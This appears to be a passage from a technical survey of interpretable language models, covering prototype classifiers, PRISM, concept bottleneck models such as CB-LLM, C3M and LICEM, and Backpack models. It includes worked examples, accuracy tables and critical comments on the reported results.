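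This design is the reverse of AxBERT. The Tsetlin Machine is a readable backbone that scores 88.34% on AG News by itself, and BERT is an opaque bypass that raises the score to 94.80%. A person can follow how the clauses produce the label, but not why BERT put the text in that cluster. Marking the added words in each clause would at least show readers which conditions came from BERT.

New texts also need keywords, so BERT has to keep running after training. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a language model only to write training data. GPT-4o generated reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as "positive because of the plot", and wrote 200 short texts for each reason. A preliminary Tsetlin Machine learned keywords from these texts and then selected which keywords to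 add to real texts, so the final predictions don't require a language model.

The resulting system scored 93.10% on AG News and 94.45% on R52, close to BERT's 94.75% and 94.26%. It did much worse on SST-2, a set of short phrases and sentences from film reviews, scoring 85.24% against BERT's 94.00%, though this was still almost ten points better than the plain machine. A few words are often enough to identify a text's topic, but its sentiment depends more on how the words combine. Question-based embeddings had a similar weakness.

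Removing the language model doesn't guarantee sensible reasons either. In one of the paper's examples, the system added "immune", "suppression" and "evasion" to the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression". The clause "immune AND suppression" then linked the sentence to cancer's ability to evade the immune system. The paper presents this as a successful correction, but the stated reason leaves out the word "no". The paper acknowledges that the preliminary machine cannot represent negation, but does not explain how a machine that matches whole words derived those three words from "immunosuppression".

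The baselines in these two papers also need checking. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping* reports that fastText, an older classifier, scores 98.10% on R8 and 94.74% on R52. *Clusters are All You Need* lists the same two figures under DBpedia and R8, so one of the papers probably has them in the wrong columns.

An earlier readable classifier, *Emb-GAM* (Singh and Gao, 2022), added up scores for phrases instead of applying rules. It used BERT to embed each short phrase of a text separately, then used a single list of trained weights to turn each embedding into a score. The prediction depends only on the sum of these scores, so each phrase contributes the same amount wherever it occurs. In film reviews, "not very" counted as strongly negative and "without resorting" as strongly positive. After training, a program can store the scores in a dictionary and use BERT only for new phrases. On four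 datasets, the method was 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuned BERT. It also needed embeddings from a BERT already fine-tuned for the task. With ordinary BERT embeddings, it scored 82.8% on SST-2, slightly below a method based on word frequencies.

### proto-lm: classifying by similar examples

Similar cases can also help explain a classifier's decision. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, built a classifier that uses them on top of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and BART. An attention layer combines the vectors of a text's words into a single vector, S. During training, the system also learns vectors called prototypes, with an equal number for each class. It measures the similarity between S and each prototype by how close they are. A final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each class.

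Suppose a film review has a similarity of 2 to a positive prototype and 0.5 to a negative one. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others:

positive score = 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75

negative score = 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

The classifier would call the review positive, and a person can see how much each prototype contributed.

Training minimises three losses together:

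L = λ₀ × prediction error + λ₁ × cohesion loss + λ₂ × separation loss

The cohesion loss is the average squared distance from S to the K furthest prototypes of the correct class. The separation loss is minus the average squared distance from S to the K nearest prototypes of other classes. With K = 1, suppose a positive review lies at distances 1 and 3 from two positive prototypes and at 2 and 5 from two negative ones. The cohesion loss is 9 and the separation loss is −4. Reducing these losses moves the furthest positive prototype closer to the review and the nearest negative one further away. In the best settings, the prediction error had only 10% to 30% of the total weight. On IMDb, a set of film reviews, a higher share lowered accuracy and produced less suitable prototypes.

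A prototype is a list of numbers, so after training the system labels it with the nearest training text from the same class. The system still calculates with the prototype's own vector, not the text's, so how well the text explains the prototype depends on how close the two vectors are. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a learned prototype in language tasks is still an open question.

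The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of proto-lm and the models it builds on. The task in SST-2, IMDb and SST-5 is to classify sentiment. In QNLI it is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI and RTE whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | SST-5 | QNLI | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.2 | 91.3 | 54.9 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 66.4 |
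| proto-lm on BERT-base | 93.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.4 | 95.6 | 57.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 | 86.6 |
| proto-lm on RoBERTa-large | 96.5 | 95.8 | 58.0 | 94.6 | 90.1 | 88.6 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that proto-lm's interpretability does not reduce performance. This is nearly right for these tasks, although all five underlying models scored 0.1 to 0.9 points lower on MNLI with prototypes. The small gains on other tasks mean little, because most baseline figures come from the models' original papers, while Xie and colleagues tuned proto-lm's settings for each task. On a set of cancer abstracts, adding prototypes to BioGPT, a biomedical language model, lowered the F1 score from 85.1 to 82.8.

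Prototypes may reduce accuracy less than ItsIRL's frozen types do, because a prototype's meaning isn't fixed in advance. Training can move proto-lm's prototypes to wherever they help the prediction most, and they get their labels afterwards. On BIOSSES, proto-lm built on PubMedBERT had a squared error of 1.32, compared with 1.14 for PubMedBERT and 1.59 for ItsIRL.

In *GAProtoNet*, Wen, Tan and Weber (2024) tested four earlier prototype classifiers on IMDb. These scored 86.7% to 92.4%, compared with 96.4% for RoBERTa-large, though weaker encoders may explain part of that gap. GAProtoNet, which uses attention to choose and mix the prototypes, reached 96.5% with RoBERTa. On a harder task, sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics, it scored 73.8%, compared with 75.5% for RoBERTa-large without prototypes.

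proto-lm's accuracy also depends on having many prototypes. With RoBERTa-large, it generally rose until there were about 1,000, close to the 1,024 numbers in the model's vectors. Xie and colleagues reason that further prototypes could not capture any more useful features. Put another way, about 1,000 similarities are enough to recover almost everything in the opaque vector, as with W2CSpace's distances. No one can read that many, so a typical explanation shows only the nearest few.

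### How faithful the prototype explanations are

To test faithfulness, Xie and colleagues removed the prototypes most similar to a text and measured how far the score for the predicted class fell, which is called comprehensiveness. They also measured the fall when they kept only those prototypes, which tests sufficiency. For example, if the full score is 10 and the most similar prototypes contribute 4, removing them lowers the score by 40%, and keeping only them lowers it by 60%.

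Removing more of the nearest prototypes lowered the score further, while removing the least similar ones changed it little. This confirms that the final layer relies on the nearest prototypes, which the design almost guarantees because the score is a weighted sum of similarities. The test does not check whether the training text shown for a prototype explains why the encoder placed the input nearby, which is less certain.

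In a second test, three workers each guessed the model's answers to 50 examples from SST-2 and 50 from QNLI, using the five nearest prototypes for each example. They were right 90.0% of the time on SST-2 and 92.0% on QNLI, compared with 87.3% and 90.3% for explanations from LIME. On SST-2, the difference is about four of 150 answers. With randomly chosen prototypes, the workers were right only 42.3% of the time on SST-2, which is worse than chance, probably because they copied the sentiment of the prototypes they saw. The test therefore shows that the nearest prototypes usually indicate the class the model chose, but not that people understood how it chose.

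The encoder remains opaque. Xie and colleagues write that proto-lm's interpretability is limited by that of the underlying language model. A person can see that a review resembles five positive ones, but not which qualities the encoder used to compare them.

### PRISM: prototypes for text generation

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that generate text, with a system called PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling). A generative model scores every word in its vocabulary at each step, so giving each prototype its own weight for each word would take too many weights. PRISM therefore compares the prototypes with the model's final vector, z, just before the model converts z into word scores.

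The program finds the prototypes most similar to z and adds them up, each multiplied by its similarity aᵢ. Whatever they leave unexplained is the residual, r:

r = z − Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ

word scores = Wz = Wr + Σᵢ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a prototype and W is the table of weights that turns a vector into word scores. Each prototype therefore always favours the same words. In one example, a children's story says that something broken "can be fixed with a little", and the model predicts the next word. One prototype mainly favours "bit", another favours practical words such as "help", and a third favours "love" and "effort". Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a short label for each prototype based on its favoured words and the nearest training passages.

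PRISM is harder to classify than proto-lm, because the two sides of the second equation are always equal. If the prototypes account for 9 out of 10 units of z, the residual is 1. Deleting the prototypes and recomputing the residual raises it to 10 but leaves the word scores unchanged. So at prediction, the prototypes divide the result into readable parts without changing it. They affect the model only during training, when extra losses shrink the residual and pull each prototype towards real word vectors and each word vector towards a prototype.

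Ley and colleagues tested the prototypes' importance by deleting their contribution and keeping the residual. In a model with 124 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, this raised the prediction loss by 8.08 from a base of 1.25. Deleting the residual and keeping the prototypes raised it by 0.64. The readable prototypes therefore account for most of the prediction, although the model could make the same prediction without splitting it into prototypes and a residual.

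The experiment also varied how many prototypes could be active at once. With 64 instead of 16, deleting the residual worsened performance by only 0.20, but each prediction was spread over more prototypes and was harder to read.

When Ley and colleagues trained the prototypes and the model together from scratch, the prototypes supplied 94% of the support for the correct next word. The share was 60% to 72% when the researchers added prototypes to an already trained model and fine-tuned only its last parts. Training from scratch gave a similar prediction loss and prototypes that lay much closer to real word vectors.

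Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary GPT-style models on the same 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to measure any loss in performance from PRISM's design. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The accuracy figures are averages over seven multiple-choice tests.

| Size and training text | GPT perplexity | PRISM perplexity | GPT accuracy (%) | PRISM accuracy (%) |
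|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

PRISM predicted text less well than the GPT model in every comparison. Its accuracy was lower in four of the five, and the exception, the largest model on FineWeb-Edu, comes from a later run with different prototype settings. Guessing would score about 36% on these tests, so the 2.35-point drop in accuracy on Nemotron-CC is about a sixth of what the GPT model had gained over guessing. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens of that text to match what GPT reached with 10 billion. At the largest size, the prototypes increased the number of weights by 1.7% and slowed training by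 less than 3%.

In return, users can trace and adjust predictions. Each training passage activates only a few prototypes, so a program can record which ones and use that record to search for the passages that influenced an output. In the small story model, this search was about 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established method that works with the whole model.

Ley and colleagues also reduced sexual content by suppressing 86 of the largest model's 16,384 prototypes, which they found by matching the prototypes' favoured words against a keyword list. Another language model rated the text for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while its rating of text quality hardly changed. They subtracted five times the prototypes' contribution, which removes it and also pushes down the words the prototypes favour. Comparing this with lowering the same words'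 scores directly would show how much the prototypes add to an ordinary word filter.

PRISM's prototypes explain only the last step of the computation. A reader can see that one of them made "help" more likely, but not why the layers below produced a vector close to that prototype. Ley and colleagues propose placing prototypes inside those layers too, so that a reader could trace which earlier prototypes led to the later ones.

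## Concept bottlenecks added to pre-trained models

In a concept bottleneck, someone chooses the concepts before training, whereas PRISM's prototypes got their labels afterward. Training ties one unit of the model to each concept, so a person should be able to correct a unit's wrong value and see the answer change.

### The original design

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the design as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into one score per concept and f turns the scores into a label. Suppose g scores restaurant reviews from 0 to 1 on three concepts, and f is a linear formula:

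total = 2 × good food − 1 × slow service − 2 × overpriced

A customer praises the food, complains about the wait and says the place is not overpriced. If g fails to account for the "not", it might give the concepts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The total is then 1.8 − 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the verdict is negative. Someone who spots the mistake can set "overpriced" to 0, which raises the total to 1.0 and makes the verdict positive.

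The weights show each concept's importance only because f is linear. Koh and colleagues used a linear f to identify birds in photographs, but a small three-layer network to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. With the network, a person can still correct a concept but can't read its importance from the weights.

In "Concept Bottleneck Models", Koh et al. (2020) used 112 concepts for the birds, such as wing colour, and ten for the x-rays, such as bone spurs. A network g predicts the concepts from the image, and f predicts the label from those concepts. In one version they trained f and g together, minimising label error + λ × concept error, and in another they trained g first. They also trained a network that predicts the concepts only as a side task and doesn't use them for the label, so the concepts are a bypass active only in training. The study therefore compares a backbone and a bypass on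 the same tasks.

| Model | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Concepts as a side task (bypass) | 0.425 | 16.2 |
| Bottleneck, trained together | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Bottleneck, concepts trained first | 0.418 | 24.3 |

The bird results fit Wang and Xie's claim about accuracy, since the bypass made the fewest errors and both backbones made more than the standard network. On the x-rays, the backbones did at least as well as everything else, probably because radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade, so predicting from them loses little. Only the bottlenecks let a person change the label by correcting a concept. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting some concepts, accuracy rose well above the standard network's.

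### How CB-LLM classifies text

Koh and colleagues needed people to label the concepts in the training data, which is expensive for text because someone has to read all of it. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CB-LLM, which doesn't need these human labels. It turns a pre-trained model such as RoBERTa or GPT-2 into a concept bottleneck model in five steps.

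The method starts with a list of concepts that ChatGPT proposes for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. This takes one request per class, and the lists ranged from 208 concepts for SST-2 to 476 for DBpedia.

The program then scores every training text on every concept. Asking a language model for each score would take about 267 million requests for DBpedia. CB-LLM instead embeds the text and the concept's name with MPNet, the encoder in SenteCon, and uses the dot product of the two vectors as the score. This took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets, whereas the language model Llama 3 8B needed almost nine hours to label 1,000 DBpedia texts.

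Next, the program corrects the scores using each text's label. It sets negative scores to zero, along with the score of any concept that ChatGPT proposed for a different class.

In the fourth step, Sun and colleagues add a layer with one unit per concept and train it, together with the language model beneath it, to reproduce the corrected scores. They measure the similarity between the layer's outputs and these scores with a variant of cosine similarity that gives the highest scores more influence.

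Finally, they train a linear layer to predict the class from the units:

score for class i = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Aⱼ + bᵢ

Aⱼ is the output of unit j, with negative values set to zero. Sun and colleagues remove negative outputs because they could mean either that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present. The training loss includes a penalty on the weights:

label error + 0.0007 × (0.99 × Σ|W| + 0.005 × ΣW²)

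The first part of the penalty drives unhelpful weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer concepts for a person to read. To explain a prediction, the program lists the concepts with the largest products Wᵢⱼ Aⱼ.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also trained a bottleneck on concept labels from Llama 3. They had the resources to label only 1,000 texts per dataset this way. This bottleneck stands in for two earlier systems that used GPT models as labellers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with RoBERTa as the underlying model. The Yelp dataset consists of customer reviews marked positive or negative.

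| Model | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| CB-LLM | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| CB-LLM without score correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Bottleneck with Llama 3 labels | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |

CB-LLM scored within 0.6 points of RoBERTa on every dataset, and slightly higher on two. When built on GPT-2, it lost at most 1.9 points, on AG News. When built on Gemma 2, a newer model with two billion weights, it beat the fine-tuned Gemma 2 by 2.3 points on Yelp. But the fine-tuned Gemma 2 scored only 96.3%, less than the much smaller RoBERTa, so Sun and colleagues may not have trained it well.

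"Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models" reports that CB-LLM clearly outperforms the bottleneck trained on Llama 3 labels, even without score correction. With RoBERTa, uncorrected CB-LLM does better only on AG News, by 0.4 points. On the other three datasets, training on Llama 3 labels for 1,000 texts worked better than training on embedding scores for the whole training set.

### What the correction does to the concepts

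Most of CB-LLM's accuracy advantage over the uncorrected version comes from using class labels to correct the concept scores, which changes what the concepts mean. Suppose a customer writes "great food, slow service", and MPNet scores the review 0.6 for good food and 0.5 for slow service. The correction changes the scores to 0.6 and 0 if the customer's overall rating was positive, or to 0 and 0.5 if it was negative. The slow-service unit is therefore trained to respond only when the overall rating is negative, even though the service was equally slow in both cases.

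A unit trained in this way partly encodes the class label as well as the concept it is named for, which is leakage. Sun and colleagues describe the correction as fixing incorrect scores, and sometimes it must do so, since MPNet can easily match a text to a concept it only resembles. But the correction also deletes true concepts from mixed reviews. Without it, CB-LLM scores between 0.9 and 5 points below RoBERTa. Some of that gap comes from MPNet's errors, so the effect on performance of keeping units true to their names probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected results.

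Sun and colleagues paid online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most strongly. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the bottleneck with Llama 3 labels averaged 2.75, though the two tied at 3.47 on SST-2. The film-review snippets that most activated the unit named "clever and unexpected humor" include a complaint about slapstick and the line "it's laughing at us", so the unit seems to respond to any mention of humour. In a second test, workers preferred CB-LLM's explanations in half of the comparisons. Both tests used only the corrected version. The first test also used only the strongest examples, so it could not distinguish a unit that responds to slow service only in negative reviews from one that always responds to it.

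Switching off individual units in the Yelp model mostly had the effects their names would suggest. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced", 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. In one of them, the customer had loved the lobster tails but resented the bill. A separate language model judged that 79% of the changed reviews complained about high prices. In the other 21%, the unit apparently represented something else, perhaps the general dissatisfaction it would learn from the correction step. Switching off "unappetizing food" changed 370 predictions, and 85% of those reviews matched the unit's name. Sun and colleagues propose such edits as a way to remove unfair considerations, but they don't report how the edits affected accuracy.

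### An unnamed pathway for generating text

A few hundred concepts can be enough to classify a review. They are not enough to write one, because knowing that a text is about sport doesn't settle whether the next word is "the" or "scored". For text generation, Sun and colleagues therefore built a version of CB-LLM on Llama 3 8B with a second set of units that have no names:

word scores = W₁c + W₂u

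The named units, c, and the unnamed units, u, both come from the model's final vector. In the main experiments, the named concepts were the classes of each dataset: two each for SST-2 and Yelp, four for AG News and 14 for DBpedia.

If u also carries the topic, training has little reason to use c, and turning up the "sport" unit will hardly affect the text. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn to defeat each other. A small classifier learns to guess the concept from u. At the same time, u learns to make the guesses useless by minimising

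Σ p log p

where the p's are the probabilities the classifier gives to the concepts. With four topics, this sum is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when it gives each topic 25%. If the training works, u ends up with no trace of the topic that the classifier can find. Sun and colleagues then discard the classifier.

The classifier is linear, so it can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. This matters less because the step from u to the word scores is also linear. A bigger obstacle is that topic and wording are hard to separate. For example, a pathway that predicts "goal" after "scored the winning" has to carry some evidence that the text is about sport.

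To test steering, Sun and colleagues set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a RoBERTa classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They measured fluency by the perplexity of the generated text under the original Llama 3 (lower is better).

| Measure | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success (%) | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
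| Steering success without adversarial training (%) | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Perplexity | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity without adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity of fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training made steering much more successful. Without it, the success rate on SST-2 was not far above the 50% expected by chance. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, the rate was only 21%, about three times chance.

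CB-LLM's perplexity was almost double that of the fine-tuned Llama 3 on Yelp and 46% higher on AG News, and it was lower only on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues still consider the two models similarly fluent, because perplexity can rise to about 500 when text breaks down, and CB-LLM does appear to write readable text. Adversarial training added just 2% to 7% to perplexity on three of the datasets but nearly doubled it on SST-2, so most of the increase on Yelp and AG News must come from the rest of the design or its training. None of these measures tests knowledge or reasoning. Sun and colleagues also list the fine-tuned Llama 3 as not steerable, although a user could steer it to some extent with the opening words of a prompt.

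They also trained a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether a user's request is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or harmful. Detection was 99.96% accurate on their test set, and setting the control units by hand had the intended effect 91% of the time.

The classifying version of CB-LLM is a backbone, since its classifications depend entirely on the named units (c). The generating version is part backbone and part bypass. Without c, u would still supply nearly everything needed to write grammatical sentences, so c is a bypass for most words. For the choice of topic, adversarial training is meant to make c the only route, as in a backbone, and the steering results measure how well this works. On DBpedia, changing only the training raised the steering score from 21% to 76%, so the architecture alone doesn't show how far a model is a backbone or a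 bypass.

### Where the side channel came from

Gao and colleagues credit such hybrid bottlenecks to two papers from 2021 and 2022, and say CB-LLM extends them to large language models. Somewhat earlier, Koh and colleagues discussed models that predict from both the input and the concepts. They warned that nobody can change a single concept in isolation in such a model, because the input also affects the label without going through the concepts.

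In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested extra unnamed units as a possible fix for leakage, an idea they attributed to Chen's concept layer for images. In a toy task that depended on three concepts, they named two and left a free unit for the third. The free unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and information still leaked between units.

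Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, were more successful. They restricted each named concept to a yes or a no, so it could not carry extra information in the decimals of a score. To make up for missing concepts, they added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 20 for a task with hospital records and 100 for the bird task. This closed the accuracy gap with ordinary bottlenecks, whose scores do leak extra information.

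Their model can also predict without the side channel. A small network learns what the unnamed units usually are for a given set of concepts, and the model uses those typical values in place of the real ones. A user can therefore choose between a more accurate prediction and one that the named concepts fully explain. Comparing the two also gives a completeness score:

C = information about the label in the concepts / information about the label in the concepts and the input

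If the concepts supply 0.6 bits and the concepts and input together supply 0.8 bits, C is 0.75, so a quarter of the useful information has to come through the side channel. For the choice of individual words in CB-LLM, C would surely be close to 0, since a topic label gives little information about the next word.

Havasi and colleagues found that correcting concepts by hand still worked with the side channel. On the hospital records, it worked as well as in a model trained on the full set of concepts, but on the bird data it was weaker when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. They achieved this without adversarial training, but their side channel carries at most 100 yes-or-no values, and their model predicts a label rather than a word. Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) treat the leakage that side channels introduce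 as harmful to interpretability, while *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) rejects the view that all leakage is undesirable.

### C3M: mixing human and machine-made labels

CB-LLM uses no human concept labels. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of them and gets the rest from ChatGPT. Its method, C3M, starts with concepts that people have labelled in some reviews, such as food, ambiance and service. ChatGPT proposes more concepts and labels all of them in every review, with some mistakes.

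C3M blends training examples in pairs so that ChatGPT's wrong labels do less damage than they would if they counted as much as human labels. One example in each pair has human labels, and the other can come from anywhere in the data. C3M mixes the two texts' internal vectors, concept labels and final labels in the same proportion, always giving the human-labelled example at least half the weight. For example, if that example gets a weight of 0.8, and people marked its service as good (1) while ChatGPT marked the other's as not good (0), the model trains towards a service score of 0.8.

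Tan and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, on two sets of reviews with concept labels, CEBaB for restaurants and IMDB-C for films.

| Model | CEBaB, concepts | CEBaB, label | IMDB-C, concepts | IMDB-C, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | – | 80.5 | – | 98.9 |
| BERT with bottleneck, no mixing | 68.2 | 77.4 | 67.3 | 97.6 |
| BERT with C3M | 70.6 | 94.4 | 70.1 | 98.2 |
| RoBERTa | – | 84.1 | – | 99.1 |
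| RoBERTa with bottleneck, no mixing | 69.9 | 82.3 | 71.0 | 98.5 |
| RoBERTa with C3M | 72.9 | 96.3 | 72.9 | 99.7 |

The plain bottleneck scored 0.6 to 3.1 points below the model it was built on, which again supports the claim that a backbone predicts somewhat less well. C3M's results are harder to believe. On CEBaB, mixing raised concept accuracy by about 3 points but raised label accuracy by 14 to 17, to a level far above that of BERT and RoBERTa without a bottleneck. Tan and colleagues call the table a conceptual summary of results from their 2024 paper, so its exact figures may not be reliable.

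On IMDB-C, the models get about three in ten concept labels wrong but still classify at least 97% of the reviews correctly from those concepts. This may be because the sentiment is obvious from a few concepts, or because the concept scores encode the sentiment directly.

Tan and colleagues also tested corrections made by hand. They report that mixing made correct edits more effective and reduced the harm from changing a concept that was already right.

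### Concept layers: onto concepts and back

CB-LLM and C3M both place their concepts just before the answer. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises CB-LLM for this placement, and for needing a new set of concepts from an outside language model for each task. Its own method inserts a layer inside an existing model. This layer projects the model's vector onto a set of concepts, which gives one readable score per concept, then rebuilds a vector from the scores and passes it to the later layers.

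For example, suppose the vector is (3, 4, 2), "economy" points along the first axis and "sport" along the second. The scores are 3 and 4, and the rebuilt vector is (3, 4, 0), so the later layers can't use whatever the third number represented. Someone who wants the model to ignore the economy can set the first score to 0, and the later layers then receive (0, 4, 0).

If a third concept lay along the third axis, the program could rebuild the vector exactly. The model would lose no accuracy, but the result would only be the same vector in other terms, as with W2CSpace's distances. The number of concepts therefore matters a lot. The experiments used 100 concepts, drawn from Wikipedia categories, in a small sentence encoder.

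A concept layer is a backbone with an opaque part on each side. Everything passes through the named scores, but a person who changes one of them can't work out the result from a list of weights, as they could with CB-LLM's classifier, because the change has to go through the remaining layers first. ItsIRL's decoder has the same drawback.

### Concept embeddings

A single number may not be enough to represent a concept, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2022) gave each concept a vector and predicted the label from all the vectors. This recovers accuracy, but the last step is no longer readable. A person can interpret a score of 0.7 for "side effects" but not the individual numbers in a vector for it.

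De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, try to keep both advantages. Their model, LICEM, predicts from single concept scores but calculates new weights for every text:

score for class i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(x) cⱼ + bᵢ(x)

Here cⱼ is the score for concept j. Small neural networks compute the weights w and the constant b from the concept vectors. In an ordinary linear bottleneck, w and b are the same for every text.

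In one example from the LICEM paper, a patient writes that a drug works but has a side effect, which most other medications also have. If "effective" scores 0.9 and "side effects" scores 0.8, fixed weights of 1 and −1.8 give a total of 0.9 − 1.44 = −0.54, so an ordinary bottleneck classifies the review as negative. LICEM can use the context to change the second weight to −0.2, which gives a positive total of 0.9 − 0.16 = 0.74.

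*Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, compares the designs. The figures are percentages of texts classified correctly. People labelled the concepts for the first three datasets, and a language model labelled them for the fourth.

| Model | CEBaB | Italian comments | Drug reviews | Depression |
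|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 88.8 | 75.7 | 63.7 | 97.2 |
| Linear bottleneck | 71.4 | 42.7 | 34.6 | 50.3 |
| Decision tree on the concepts | 77.2 | 65.0 | 47.2 | 83.1 |
| Concept embeddings | 89.6 | 77.0 | 66.8 | 97.1 |
| LICEM | 89.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 | 96.5 |

LICEM comes close to the model without concepts on every dataset. The ordinary linear bottleneck does far worse here than in CB-LLM, partly because these tasks have only a few concepts (six for depression), while CB-LLM uses hundreds. But the linear baseline also seems poorly trained. All six depression concepts are symptoms, so adding them up should work reasonably well, yet the linear baseline scored 50.3% and a decision tree on the same concepts scored 83.1%. The tree is also readable and is the fairer comparison, and LICEM beats it by 8 to 16 points.

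A variant of LICEM needs no human labels because the language model that encodes the text also labels each concept as present or absent. It scored 88.8%, 83.5%, 66.5% and 97.0% on the four datasets.

LICEM regains accuracy by giving up a fixed rule. A person can read the weights for a text once the network has produced them, but can't tell in advance how side effects will count in the next text, or why the network produced a particular weight. The weights can also carry the answer themselves. If "good food" scores 0.9, a weight of +1 makes the total positive and a weight of −1 makes it negative, so the network can produce either prediction without changing any concept score. The constant b could do the same by itself. The 2025 version adds penalties that keep b small and most weights near zero, which shortens the formula but doesn't stop the weights from carrying the answer.

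In one published example, a customer liked the food but felt rushed, and LICEM's explanation for its positive verdict was "+1 Good Food". When the review also included a complaint about noise, the explanation stayed the same. Both verdicts were right, but neither explanation shows why the service and the noise did not count.

Concept embeddings can also respond weakly when a person corrects a concept. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues therefore changed concepts at random during training so that the model would learn to depend on the concepts. *V-CEM*, a later model by some of the same researchers (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), keeps the accuracy of concept embeddings in tests on text and images. On unfamiliar data, it responds to corrections about as well as an ordinary bottleneck.

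## Models trained from the start with a readable layer: Backpack and Steerling-8B

Most of the concept bottlenecks above were added to language models that had already learned to represent text. If a model is trained with its readable layer from the start, the rest of the network can adapt to it, so the layer might reduce accuracy less. PRISM supports this idea only weakly. Its prototypes accounted for more of the prediction when Ley and colleagues trained them together with the model, but the model predicted text about equally well either way.

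The evaluations of Backpack and Steerling-8B compare readable models with ordinary ones, all trained from scratch on the same text. This measures how much the readable layer reduces performance, but not whether adding it after training would reduce performance more.

### How a Backpack predicts the next word

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a model that predicts each word from a stock of fixed vectors. Every item in its vocabulary has 16 sense vectors, which are the same in every text. Only their weights depend on the context:

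oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of word j, αₗᵢⱼ is its weight at position i, and oᵢ is the vector from which the model predicts the next word. The weights are never negative, and for each sense l they add up to one across the words read so far. A single matrix then turns oᵢ into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "popular science", and consider only one sense of each word. If the sense of "science" gives "fiction" a score of 4 as the next word and the sense of "popular" gives it 1, then with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 the total score for "fiction" is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. No further layers follow this weighted sum, so a sense vector always favours the same words, and the context decides only how strongly. One sense of "science" favours "fiction" and "denial", another "settled", and a third "experiments".

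The model learns these senses during training, and they are not dictionary meanings. Hewitt and colleagues worked out what each sense does by listing the words it favours most. The same sense number often has a similar role for many words. For example, sense 12 favours related words for almost every word, and sense 3 favours likely continuations, such as "cutter" after "pizza". The lists give only a partial view, because each sense changes the score of every word in the vocabulary.

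A Backpack is a backbone, since information reaches the prediction only through the sense vectors. But a Transformer, the type of network used in BERT and GPT models, computes the weights on those vectors. A person can see that a sense of "science" made "fiction" likely, but not why the Transformer gave that sense so much weight. LICEM's changing weights raised the same problem.

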